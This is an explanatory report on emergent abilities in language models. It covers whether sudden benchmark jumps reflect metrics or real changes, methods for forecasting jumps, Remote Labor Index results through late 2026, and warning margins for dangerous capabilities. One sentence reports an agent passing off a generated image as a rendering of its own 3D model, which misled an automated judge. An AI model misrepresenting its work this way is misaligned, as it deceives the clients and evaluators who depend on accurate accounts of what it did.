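Evaluators should base forecasts of task success on accuracy given a correct start, and check those forecasts against full runs on some tasks the agent can finish. Without that check, they can't know whether the scored steps are the ones that matter. When ranking agents, they should publish partial and strict scores together, because an agent that starts tasks well may be bad at finishing them.

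No partial score yet gives a good upper limit on how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task when success is rare. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating* concludes that only full end-to-end runs can be trusted for critical decisions, but measuring a rare success this way takes too many runs to be practical. The milestone method is still useful as a warning, because if its estimate is worryingly high, the true rate is probably higher still. A low estimate is only weak evidence that the true rate is low.

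## Which abilities still appear suddenly under gradual scores?

Performance on difficult multiple-choice exams is the best-documented case. In one large set of models, it stayed at chance and then rose sharply, whether researchers counted right answers or measured the probability of the right option. Small networks also learn some rules abruptly by every ordinary measure, although researchers who look inside them find steady progress beforehand. Some jumps therefore still appear when the metric changes, but that alone does not show that the underlying skills developed suddenly.

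### Exams with one-letter answers

Multiple-choice questions are a useful test case because errors cannot build up over a one-letter answer. Accuracy still scores each answer as all or nothing, but the probability the model gives to the right option can serve as a gradual score.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters. The models had nearly identical designs, the same token list and the same mixture of English and Chinese training text, so they differed mainly in size and amount of training. The team tested them on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

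On eight of the datasets, including reading comprehension and trivia, scores improved from the start. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two gradual measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold appeared under both, as it had under accuracy. A shortage of questions can't explain the flat part on MMLU. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a model that guesses will usually score within half a percentage point of 25%, and even a small real ability would have shown up. Du and colleagues did not apply gradual scores to the two mathematics sets, so strict marking of long answers could still explain the threshold there.

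The question format doesn't explain the threshold either. RACE, a reading-comprehension test, uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples, as MMLU does, but its scores rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU has a threshold because it is harder, since it requires knowledge from many subjects while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

After the threshold, scores climbed gradually as the loss fell, so only the start of the ability was abrupt. Emergence is usually defined as both sharp and unpredictable, and this result fits the second criterion better, since extending the trend from models with a loss above 2.2 would have predicted that scores would stay at chance level. The 2.2 threshold, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the correct next token, also has no general meaning. Du and colleagues warn that the loss depends on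 the token list and the training text, so models trained on different text can't be compared this way.

### When a better Brier score is not progress

On MMLU, Du and colleagues' models improved their Brier scores well before the threshold, while their accuracy stayed at chance (25%). Du and colleagues do not count this as progress, because a model that guesses overconfidently can improve its Brier score just by becoming less certain.

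This version of the score sums the squared errors on all four options, so lower is better. The table gives the average score for four imaginary models on a test where each letter is the correct answer equally often.

| Behaviour of the model | Accuracy | Probability of the right option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of option A | 25% | 25% | 1.50 |
| Gives every option 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
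| Always certain, and right 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 1.20 |
| Gives the right option 40% and the others 20% each | 100% | 40% | 0.48 |

The first two models both answer no better than chance, but the second scores twice as well. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing and count only improvement beyond it. By this standard, their models did not improve until the loss fell to the threshold.

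Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored. They infer from how low some of the scores are that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, the guessing baselines would be between 0.16 and 0.25, and only the largest model would beat them. Du and colleagues raise a related objection to a study by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, which found that the loss on correct options falls smoothly across BIG-bench. The loss on incorrect options falls too, and the two diverge only late in training.

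The third row of the table shows that an overconfident model can score worse than the 0.75 baseline while answering far more questions correctly than a guesser. The MMLU results still count against smooth improvement, because accuracy and the probability of the right option were also at chance.

### Other evidence from language models

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a later study in which Elhady and colleagues continued training Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on text in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. Only one version also received some English. The two versions ended up equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the score of the version with English jumped by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other version's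 score never rose sharply. Without English, the model had quickly lost its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

Berti and colleagues say this contradicts Du and colleagues. It contradicts the broad idea that loss determines ability, but not the narrower result, which held the training text fixed.

Sun and Wang looked for thresholds in the scores of thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. The number of models makes this look like stronger evidence against sudden jumps than it is. Their statistical method fits smooth curves by design, and pooling model families whose thresholds fall at different sizes would blur a jump that occurs in each family.

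Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest how both sides could be right. They trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the size where the ability appears, the runs split into those that had learned the task and those that had not, and the share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. If 10% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a developer who trains a single model at each size will most likely see a failure and then a success, which looks like a jump on the curve. The two groups still appeared under a gradual score when they retrained parts of two Qwen models on MMLU-style questions with 80 starting points.

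On this account, where a jump appears on the usual curve depends partly on luck. Developers seldom train a large model more than once, so readers can't tell from published curves whether a jump reflects a threshold or a lucky run.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat overall score can also hide gains on some questions and losses on others. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty. Its gradual score depends only on the probability of the right option. As models grew, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, which is about where overall accuracy began to rise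 sharply.

Suppose a larger model assigns the right answer a probability of 35% on one half of a test and 15% on the other, where a smaller model assigned 25% on both. The average stays at 25%, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the larger model had learned nothing.

Under the gradual score, overall performance on MMLU and on a set of arithmetic questions still rose sharply beyond the threshold, but the rise on Persian-QA, a set of questions in Persian, became smooth. The MMLU result agrees with that of Du and colleagues, although the 56 models came from many developers.

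Wu and Lo attribute the decline on hard questions to a tempting misreading. One physics question asks where heat doesn't flow under the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the right option an average probability of 18%, lower than any other option. One of the two options they preferred would have been right if the question had asked where heat does flow. A model that has begun to learn physics but still overlooks negation can do worse on such a question than one that guesses.

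A bias towards certain answer positions could explain part of the pattern. Wu and Lo defined a question as easy if the smaller models, on average, gave its right answer a high probability. Suppose that the very smallest models spread their probability evenly and somewhat larger ones favour option A. Questions whose answer is A would then count as easy and questions whose answer is D as hard. Between those two sizes, scores would rise on the "easy" questions and fall on the "hard" ones, though no model had learned anything. In the easy question that Wu and Lo print, about support for the Social Security Act in 1935, the small models gave the four options 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%, in the order listed. This could reflect knowledge of the answer or a bias towards options near the top of the list. Sorting the questions by the results of a separate set of models would help to settle this.

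### Progress that the loss does not show

Small networks provide the clearest examples of steady progress beneath a flat score. Researchers can train them many times and take them apart afterwards.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on a task called sparse parity. The network is given a string of, say, 50 bits and must output whether the number of ones in three secret positions is odd or even. A rule that uses two of the right positions and one wrong one is correct exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Most of the networks showed no visible progress for a long time, and then their errors quickly disappeared.

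Barak and colleagues proved for simplified networks that training strengthens the right solution little by little from the start. In one of these proofs, the network's error rate stays at 49% or higher for nearly all of training, although the network is getting closer to the answer throughout. Their experiments also suggest that training does not search at random for the right positions. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions from 50, so if each run began with a random guess, about 51 runs in a million would succeed at once. They made a million runs and saw no early successes. The time a network needed also depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on the examples it saw, which is not how a random search behaves.

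In a related effect called *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a small network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The loss on the unseen sums also stayed high until then, so an ordinary gradual score would not have revealed the progress.

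Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method by examining its weights:

1. It turns each of the two numbers into an angle on a circle, and does this at five different speeds of rotation, which they call key frequencies.
2. It combines the two angles into the angle of the sum, using standard identities for sines and cosines.
3. It compares the result with the angle of each possible answer. At the right answer all five frequencies agree, so that answer gets the highest score.

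When the researchers removed the five key frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it.

This gave them two new measures. The loss when only the key frequencies remain measures how good the general method has become on its own, and the loss when only those frequencies are missing measures how much the network relies on them. Both changed continuously before the jump. During training, the network first memorised the examples, then built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers because the training procedure penalised large weights. Accuracy on new sums jumped in this last phase, when the general method was already in place.

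However, Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only after they understood the finished network. Someone watching the training as it happened would not have known which five frequencies to track.

### Abrupt changes under a smooth average

A smooth overall loss can also be the sum of many abrupt changes. If a hundred skills each switch on at a different moment, their average rises in a hundred small steps and looks smooth.

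In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) look for sudden changes without choosing in advance which skills to look for. Training moves a model's weights in many directions at once. Their method estimates how much the movement in each direction between two saved versions of the model lowered the loss on each token, then groups tokens whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction.

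The new method was first tested on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that involve carrying. Only 51% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% under the new method. The model had learned to carry at a distinct point in training, but the ordinary loss curves did not show it. In a 40-million-parameter model of English, the method found groups that correspond to points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

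Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 35.5% of the groups in the addition model contained a hidden breakthrough, compared with none when they used the ordinary loss. This count is weaker evidence of suddenness than it seems, because they define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when a curve changes pace most sharply, and nearly every curve, even a gentle one, has such a moment. A breakthrough is hidden if it comes after the overall loss has flattened out, so the count shows that learning continued in that period. The evidence that some of this learning was abrupt comes from the shapes of the individual curves.

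*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence of an abrupt change because it compares two abilities in the same model using the same gradual score. The model, with 2.4 million parameters, read several labelled sequences of numbers, each produced by its own hidden rule. Later a label reappeared, and the model had to continue that sequence. It had to remember which sequence the label referred to in order to predict the first item, but for later items it could work out the sequence from the item it had just seen.

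The average squared error on a single uninterrupted sequence fell gradually during training. The error on the first item after a repeated label stayed high and then dropped steeply, after about 15 million training examples with one sequence to remember and about 25 million with five. The model had learned to predict the second item much earlier. The charts use logarithmic scales, which compress the later part of training and make a late drop look steeper than it would on a linear axis, but the difference in timing between the two items does not depend on the scale.

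To check that separate mechanisms were involved, Daniels and colleagues replaced the repeated label with that of another sequence. Errors on the first item rose steeply at the stage of training where they had fallen with the original label, while errors on later items hardly changed. So the model had begun to use labels, but only for the first item. The team found a similar gap between the first and second tokens of a translation in saved versions of OLMo, an openly published language model, so the effect also occurs outside their artificial task.

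### Abilities that need several skills at once

An ability can also appear suddenly because it combines skills that each improve smoothly. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image-generating models by Okawa and colleagues, gives this explanation for abilities that require a model to combine concepts. The chance of success is then the product of the success rates on each skill, rather than on each step.

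The next table shows two imaginary tasks that each need five skills. In the first task, all five improve together. In the second, four are already at 95% and the fifth develops late.

| Model | Task 1: each of the five skills | Task 1: success | Task 2: the late skill | Task 2: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |
| B | 50% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| C | 70% | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| D | 85% | 44% | 60% | 49% |
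| E | 95% | 77% | 95% | 77% |

The two tasks have almost the same success rates, but for different reasons. No skill in the first task improves suddenly, whereas the late skill in the second rises from 15% to 60% between models C and D, and that jump still needs an explanation.

A researcher can give credit for each correct digit of a long sum, but the answer to an exam question is one letter, which doesn't show which of the necessary skills the model had. If a model guesses among four options whenever it lacks a skill, the success rates for task 1 become exam scores of 25%, 27%, 38%, 58% and 83%. The probability of the right option would also stay near 25% for the first two models, and any other score that uses only the answers would show similarly little progress. The results of Du and colleagues on MMLU are therefore compatible with skills that grew smoothly all along.

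Sparse parity is the extreme case, because knowing two of the three positions doesn't improve a network's answers at all. Only tests of the separate skills, or measurements inside the network, could detect such partial knowledge.

### How far small networks are a guide

Grokking depends on a network memorising its training data long before it generalises, which rarely happens in pre-training. Du and colleagues report that 93.4% of the documents in their training text appeared only once, and that language models generally fit their text too loosely. They suggest that a model might still have fully learned some patterns in the text, such as addition, while only partly learning the rest. This is possible, but they did not test it. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Abramov and colleagues that produced grokking on questions requiring several linked facts, which is closer to ordinary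 language, though the researchers had to expand the set of facts to produce it.

The jumps in these experiments also happened during the training of a single network, not as models got larger. The two are related, because larger models usually train on more data, but knowing why a network of fixed size learns a rule when it does doesn't necessarily explain why a smaller one never learns it.

Larger models and problems also create practical difficulties. Nanda and colleagues needed to know the network's exact method, which is far harder to work out for a large model answering an exam question than for a tiny one adding two numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured their models every 20 training steps and say that this may take too many resources for larger models. Even within parity puzzles, Barak and colleagues found that the pattern relating training time to problem size broke down on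 larger problems.

Some evidence on larger models does point to internal changes. According to Berti and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found components for handling abstract patterns, such as "the third item repeats the first", in three families of models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four versions of the older GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust form of the first of these components and did poorly on the matching task. Since GPT-2 also had different training data, size may not be the reason.

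### Telling the causes apart

Jumps have at least three causes, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Cause of the jump | Evidence that identifies it | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring method | The same answers improve smoothly under a gradual score, and the improvement goes beyond what guessing would earn | Part of GPT-3's gain in arithmetic |
| A combination of skills | Separate tests show each skill improving smoothly, and together they predict success on the whole task | Combining concepts in image generation |
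| A change inside the network | One skill jumps under a gradual score, and altering the relevant part of the network or its input affects that skill alone | Recalling a sequence from its label |

These causes can occur together. A model that suddenly learns to carry will get more digits right, and strict scoring of long sums will then exaggerate the improvement. A gradual change inside a network can also have a sudden effect, as it did in the network that learned clock arithmetic. Whatever the underlying cause, opposite trends on different questions and chance variation between training runs can alter the shape of a curve.

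Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on the definition. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose 2025 argument Berti and colleagues adopt, would call a behaviour emergent only when researchers have found a simpler internal mechanism that explains it. By that standard, a sudden rise in a benchmark score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have not been examined for such a mechanism.

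MMLU, the most widely cited example, doesn't yet belong in any row of the table. Gradual scores make it unlikely that the metric caused the jump, but they don't show whether the cause was a combination of skills or a change inside the network. To answer a question, a model has to know the relevant facts, apply them, and pick the letter of the matching option. Separate tests of these abilities, on models from both sides of the threshold and with several training runs at each size, would show whether one of them arrived late or all of them had been improving together.

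## Can a sudden jump be forecast from gradual measures?

Gradual measures can sometimes be used to forecast a sudden jump, but usually not far ahead. Researchers have predicted the strict scores of a language model 1.6 times larger than the ones they extrapolated from. They have also predicted the point at which an ability would appear in models with up to about four times more training compute. Those successes involved small models and short tasks. For AI agents, researchers could tell from gradual measures that progress was under way, but not how large the next jump would be. Such measures can still give early warning of dangerous abilities if evaluators test often and leave a wide margin.

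### Small errors in step accuracy

On a 100-step task that allows no mistakes, a model with 98% accuracy per step has a 13% chance of success. The chance rises to 37% at 99% accuracy and 61% at 99.5%. Even if a forecaster predicts the next model's step accuracy to within one percentage point, their estimate of its success rate could be wrong by a factor of almost three.

Sampling error alone can make a forecast imprecise, even for a model that already exists. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 test steps right, its true step accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 98.4% to 99.6%, which implies a success rate between 20% and 68% on the 100-step task. Testing 10,000 steps with the same measured accuracy narrows the range of success rates to between 30% and 45%. Both ranges assume a constant error rate, but the rate tends to rise on long mechanical tasks, so the real uncertainty is wider.

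Forecasting roughly when models will manage a task is easier than forecasting how often the next model will succeed at it. If the predicted error rate per step is off by a factor of two, the predicted horizon length is also off by about a factor of two. When horizons double every four months, the predicted date is then off by only about four months.

Sinha and colleagues pointed out that horizons can keep doubling with ever smaller gains in step accuracy. For the 50% horizon to grow from 400 steps to 800, step accuracy only has to rise from 99.83% to 99.91%, and a test with a few hundred steps would probably miss that difference. Forecasters should therefore use a test long enough to catch rare errors and plot the error rate on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the horizon covers the same distance.

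The forecast also depends on whether the trend continues and how fast. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that the horizons METR measures were doubling about every 3.5 months by early 2026, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months. Over two years, the faster rate gives a forecast about ten times as high.

### The wrong options matter too

Errors cannot compound in a multiple-choice answer, yet scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the stage of marking at which the predictability disappears. The software marks a question in three stages:

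1. It records the log-likelihood of the right option, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives this option out of everything it could write.
2. It divides the probability of the right option by the total probability of all the listed options.
3. It calculates the score. Accuracy is 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 otherwise, while the Brier score uses the squared errors.

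The team tested five families of open models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely each quantity tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-likelihood of the right option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. After the second stage, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The correlation was weaker still for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

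The Brier score did not restore the link, although the 2023 mirage paper, also led by Rylan Schaeffer, had used it to smooth out jumps. The score is calculated from the second-stage shares, so it can't recover information lost in that stage.

Suppose that on a question with two options, three successively larger models give the right option probabilities of 1%, 8% and 30%, and the wrong one 2%, 20% and 25%. The right option's probability rises every time, but its share of the two options' combined probability goes from 33% to 29% to 55%, and the models answer wrong, wrong and right. Someone who tracked only the right option could not predict the switch. Such fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because the answer to each one depends on whether a particular wrong option is ahead of the right one.

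Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question. On several benchmarks, the probabilities of right and wrong options rose together as compute grew, so the wrong ones may follow trends of their own. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the study did not try to extrapolate them.

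This joint rise also means that part of the smooth improvement in log-likelihood is unrelated to choosing the correct answer. A model that learns what kind of answer a question needs will raise the probability of every plausible option. The study measures correlations and makes no forecasts, so its 90% figure shows that log-likelihood moves reliably with compute, but doesn't show that log-likelihood can predict a score.

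### Counting rare successes

A more direct approach is to measure the strict score itself, finely enough to see it rise while it is still almost zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues had a model answer the same question repeatedly until it succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts. A model that first succeeds on its 4,000th attempt gets an estimated success rate of 0.025%.

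They combined this with a formula for how the success rate should grow with the number of parameters, *N*:

success = exp(−*c* × *N*^−α)

Here *c* and α are positive constants that depend on the task. This is the curve from the mirage paper, with the length of the answer included in *c*. Plotting the logarithm of −ln(success) against the logarithm of *N* gives a straight line, which a forecaster can extend.

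Suppose a model with 300 million parameters succeeds once in 9,200 attempts, and one with a billion parameters succeeds once in 150. Both would most likely score zero on a 50-question test, but the line through those two results predicts a success rate of 21% at 10 billion parameters. The rate will be 14% if the true slope is a fifth shallower than the measured one, or 28% if it is a fifth steeper.

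Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of the one with 2.4 billion:

| Test | Training text | Predicted success | Actual success | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Mixture | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
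| Date Understanding | Mixture | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | Mixture | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's summary highlights the 0.05%, the best of the four results, though even the worst is impressive for a success rate of about one in 400. But the largest model was only 1.6 times bigger than the next largest, and it still failed more than 94% of the time on every test. The experiment shows that rare successes follow a regular curve, but not that the curve holds up to a level at which the ability is useful.

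Fitting a separate curve to each question improved the forecasts, because scores on easy questions reach their maximum while those on hard ones are still near zero. A single curve for the whole test overestimated the two HumanEval scores by 9% and 21%.

Models improved faster than the formula predicts on five of eight tasks that required them to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. The other three tasks gave too little data to judge. Hu and colleagues call this faster improvement *accelerated emergence*, and they proved that compounding errors cannot cause it. If every step of a task follows the formula, the success rate of the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it.

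Hu and colleagues propose that a large model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that its success depends mainly on whichever one works best. A mechanism that is useless in small models but improves quickly with size could then overtake the one that small models rely on. A curve drawn from small models would describe only the earlier mechanism. This idea fits the data better than the simple formula, but each task had only 20 questions, and they describe their test of the idea as superficial. They also fitted these curves after the fact rather than trying to predict them.

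### Teaching small models the task early

Counting rare successes doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because guessing hides them. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU couldn't have been used to forecast the jump either, because they could see it only after some models had passed it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to locate such a threshold using only models that had not reached it.

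They used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A model that scores at chance when it sees a few examples in its prompt may do better after training on several hundred. The method has four steps:

1. Take saved versions of a small model from different points in its pre-training.
2. Fine-tune each version several times, with a different number of examples each time.
3. For each number of examples, find the pre-training loss at which the score begins to climb. With more examples, the climb begins in weaker models.
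4. Fit a curve to this relationship and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The curve is

threshold loss = *k* × (ln *D*)^α + *C*

where *D* is the number of examples and the other letters are constants to be fitted. Snell and colleagues fitted it to a 3-billion-parameter model from the OpenLLaMA series and checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. With all the saved versions of the small model, the method succeeded on all four tests they tried.

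They then removed the strongest versions of the small model to see how far ahead the method could reach:

| Test | Longest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Forecasts made further ahead of the jump failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones also failed, but narrowly, and Snell and colleagues attributed this to noise.

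The tolerance of 0.1 in loss is generous. In another experiment, they estimated that Meta's Llama 2 models, which reached 70 billion parameters, would need a loss about 0.15 lower to begin solving the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. They estimated that this would take a model with 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in size. Smaller models need less extra size for the same improvement, and most of the forecasts were well inside the tolerance, but a forecast that barely counted as a success could have an error about as large as its lead. Checking the Llama 2 forecast would require training a larger model on the same text.

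Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's, which forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. But those forecasts covered abilities that had already begun to improve, and OpenAI did not disclose its method. Berti and colleagues describe another approach, by Zhang and colleagues, who used simpler tasks whose scores correlate with later performance on the target task. Zhang and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than other abilities, but not impossible.

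All these experiments used models that differ mostly in size and training text. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which account for much of the progress since then, need not change the pre-training loss. Snell and colleagues warn that their forecasts may not carry over to models trained differently. They also expect fine-tuning on one task to help less when an agent has to combine many skills.

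### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a recent test of whether anyone could have forecast a jump in agents' performance. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay or as samples of their work, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

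This is an all-or-nothing score on a long task. The last column of the table applies the product rule in reverse, taking the negative natural logarithm of each automation rate to get the average number of fatal mistakes per project that would produce that rate.

| Agent | Automation rate | Implied fatal mistakes per project |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.2% | 3.2 |
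| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 17.9% | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 0.9 |

The first three rates come from the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the last two from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The projects vary widely in difficulty, so the last column is only a convenient scale. On that scale, the burden of mistakes halved in the eight or nine months to July 2026, then halved again in about four months.

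Extending the first of those halvings would have given a forecast of about 26% for November, and a straight line through the automation rates would have given about 22%. Both forecasts would have been right about a large rise but far too low.

### Was the relative score already rising?

Mazeika and colleagues expected the automation rate to be too coarse while agents were failing almost everything, so they also calculated an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Judges compared two agents' work on the same project and chose whichever was closer to what the client wanted. The human professionals' score was fixed at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-rated side. In October 2025 the agents' scores ranged from 411 to 509.

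| Agent | Automation rate | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 1.7% | 436 |
| GPT-5 (computer use) | 0.8% | 431 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 |

The Elo score measures something that the automation rate doesn't. GPT-5's automation rate was twice as high with one set of tools as with the other, but the difference was four projects instead of two. Its Elo scores with the two sets were almost identical, which is more believable.

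The table gives little support for the paper's description of the Elo results as "steady improvement" or its observation that newer models generally do better. ChatGPT agent, from July 2025, ranked above GPT-5 from August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September. The models also came out within a few months of each other, which is too short a period to establish a trend. The relative score could tell weak agents apart near the floor, but the evidence doesn't show that it was already rising over time.

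Converting the Elo score into an automation rate would also have been hard. Under the usual formula, Manus, with 509 points, should match a professional on about 5.6% of projects, but it did so on only 2.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the formula gives 3.3%, four times the actual rate.

Other gradual scores also gave no sign of the last jump. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026, *Agents on Rails*), and Fable 5.2 followed about ten weeks later with an automation rate more than twice as high. Over the same interval, by Anthropic's figures, partial credit on a set of computer tasks rose from 83.5% to 89.3%, and rubric scores on a test of office work rose from 61.5% to 66.1%. On the office test's own Elo scale, Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 (1,800 to 1,785), yet its automation rate was about half as high (21.3%). These are different tests and need not agree,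 but they are the kind of evidence a forecaster would have had.

### Why the forecasts missed

Part of the rise came from changes in how the evaluators ran the agents. The original tests allowed up to $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the budget for the July 2026 results was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work until it was good enough. An extrapolation that attributes the whole rise to better models will confuse these changes with real progress.

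Automated marking also became inaccurate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about four earlier agents, which had an average automation rate of 3.3%. It then greatly overestimated the rates of two newer agents, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3% and Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.3%, though it still ranked the agents almost correctly. GPT-5.5 had presented a picture from an image generator as a rendering of its own 3D model, which could be detected only by opening the model. A conversion fitted when nearly all attempts fail may stop working when successes become common.

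Partial scores are easier to convert into pass rates once many agents pass. On a test of professional work described in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the top six agents have average partial scores between 69.8% and 77.4% and pass rates between 41% and 45.9%. A curve fitted to such results could help estimate the next model's pass rate on the same test, but by then the jump has already happened. Mazeika and colleagues also tried detailed rubrics and found them inadequate, because work could meet every listed requirement and still fall short of professional standards.

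Forecasts based on task length would have done no better. Agents succeeded about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, so METR's time horizons, which depend on longer tasks being harder, don't fit this benchmark.

People who combined several kinds of evidence did fairly well. In a February 2026 snapshot of the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, when no agent had passed 5%, traders gave only a 6% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be below 10%. Their middle estimate was about 30%, and they gave a one-in-three chance to 40% or more. The market counts only scores published by the benchmark's developers, so Anthropic's figure doesn't settle it. Still, the traders expected a jump when the strict score had barely moved, though their range was very wide, with sizeable probabilities on everything from 10%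 to over 50%.

The automation rate does not forecast how many freelancers' jobs AI will take over. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that such freelance projects are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean full automation.

### Warnings of dangerous abilities

Safety policies often name an ability, such as breaking into a defended network without help, and require stronger precautions once a model has it. If evaluators wait for the first complete success, the warning may come too late. On AISI's 32-step cyber range, a warning triggered at an average of half the steps would have come two months before the first full run.

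The product rule gives a rough way to choose a margin. If the average number of fatal mistakes halves, the success rate rises to its square root, so 1% becomes 10% and 25% becomes 50%. Suppose a policy must prevent anyone from using a model that succeeds at a dangerous task more than 10% of the time, and the average number of fatal mistakes halves every 3.5 months, the same time METR's horizons take to double. The table shows how low the success rate has to be today for the next model to stay under the limit until the next test. The last column gives the number of attempts, all of them failures, needed to show with 95% confidence that today's rate is that low.

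| Time until the next test | Highest acceptable success rate now | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 49 |
| 2 months | 3.3% | 91 |
| 3.5 months | 1% | 299 |
| 7 months | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

At $50 per attempt, 299 attempts cost about $15,000 and 30,000 cost $1.5 million, so testing twice as often is much cheaper than trying to prove that the success rate is tiny. The milestone method would be cheaper still, but its estimates tend to be too low.

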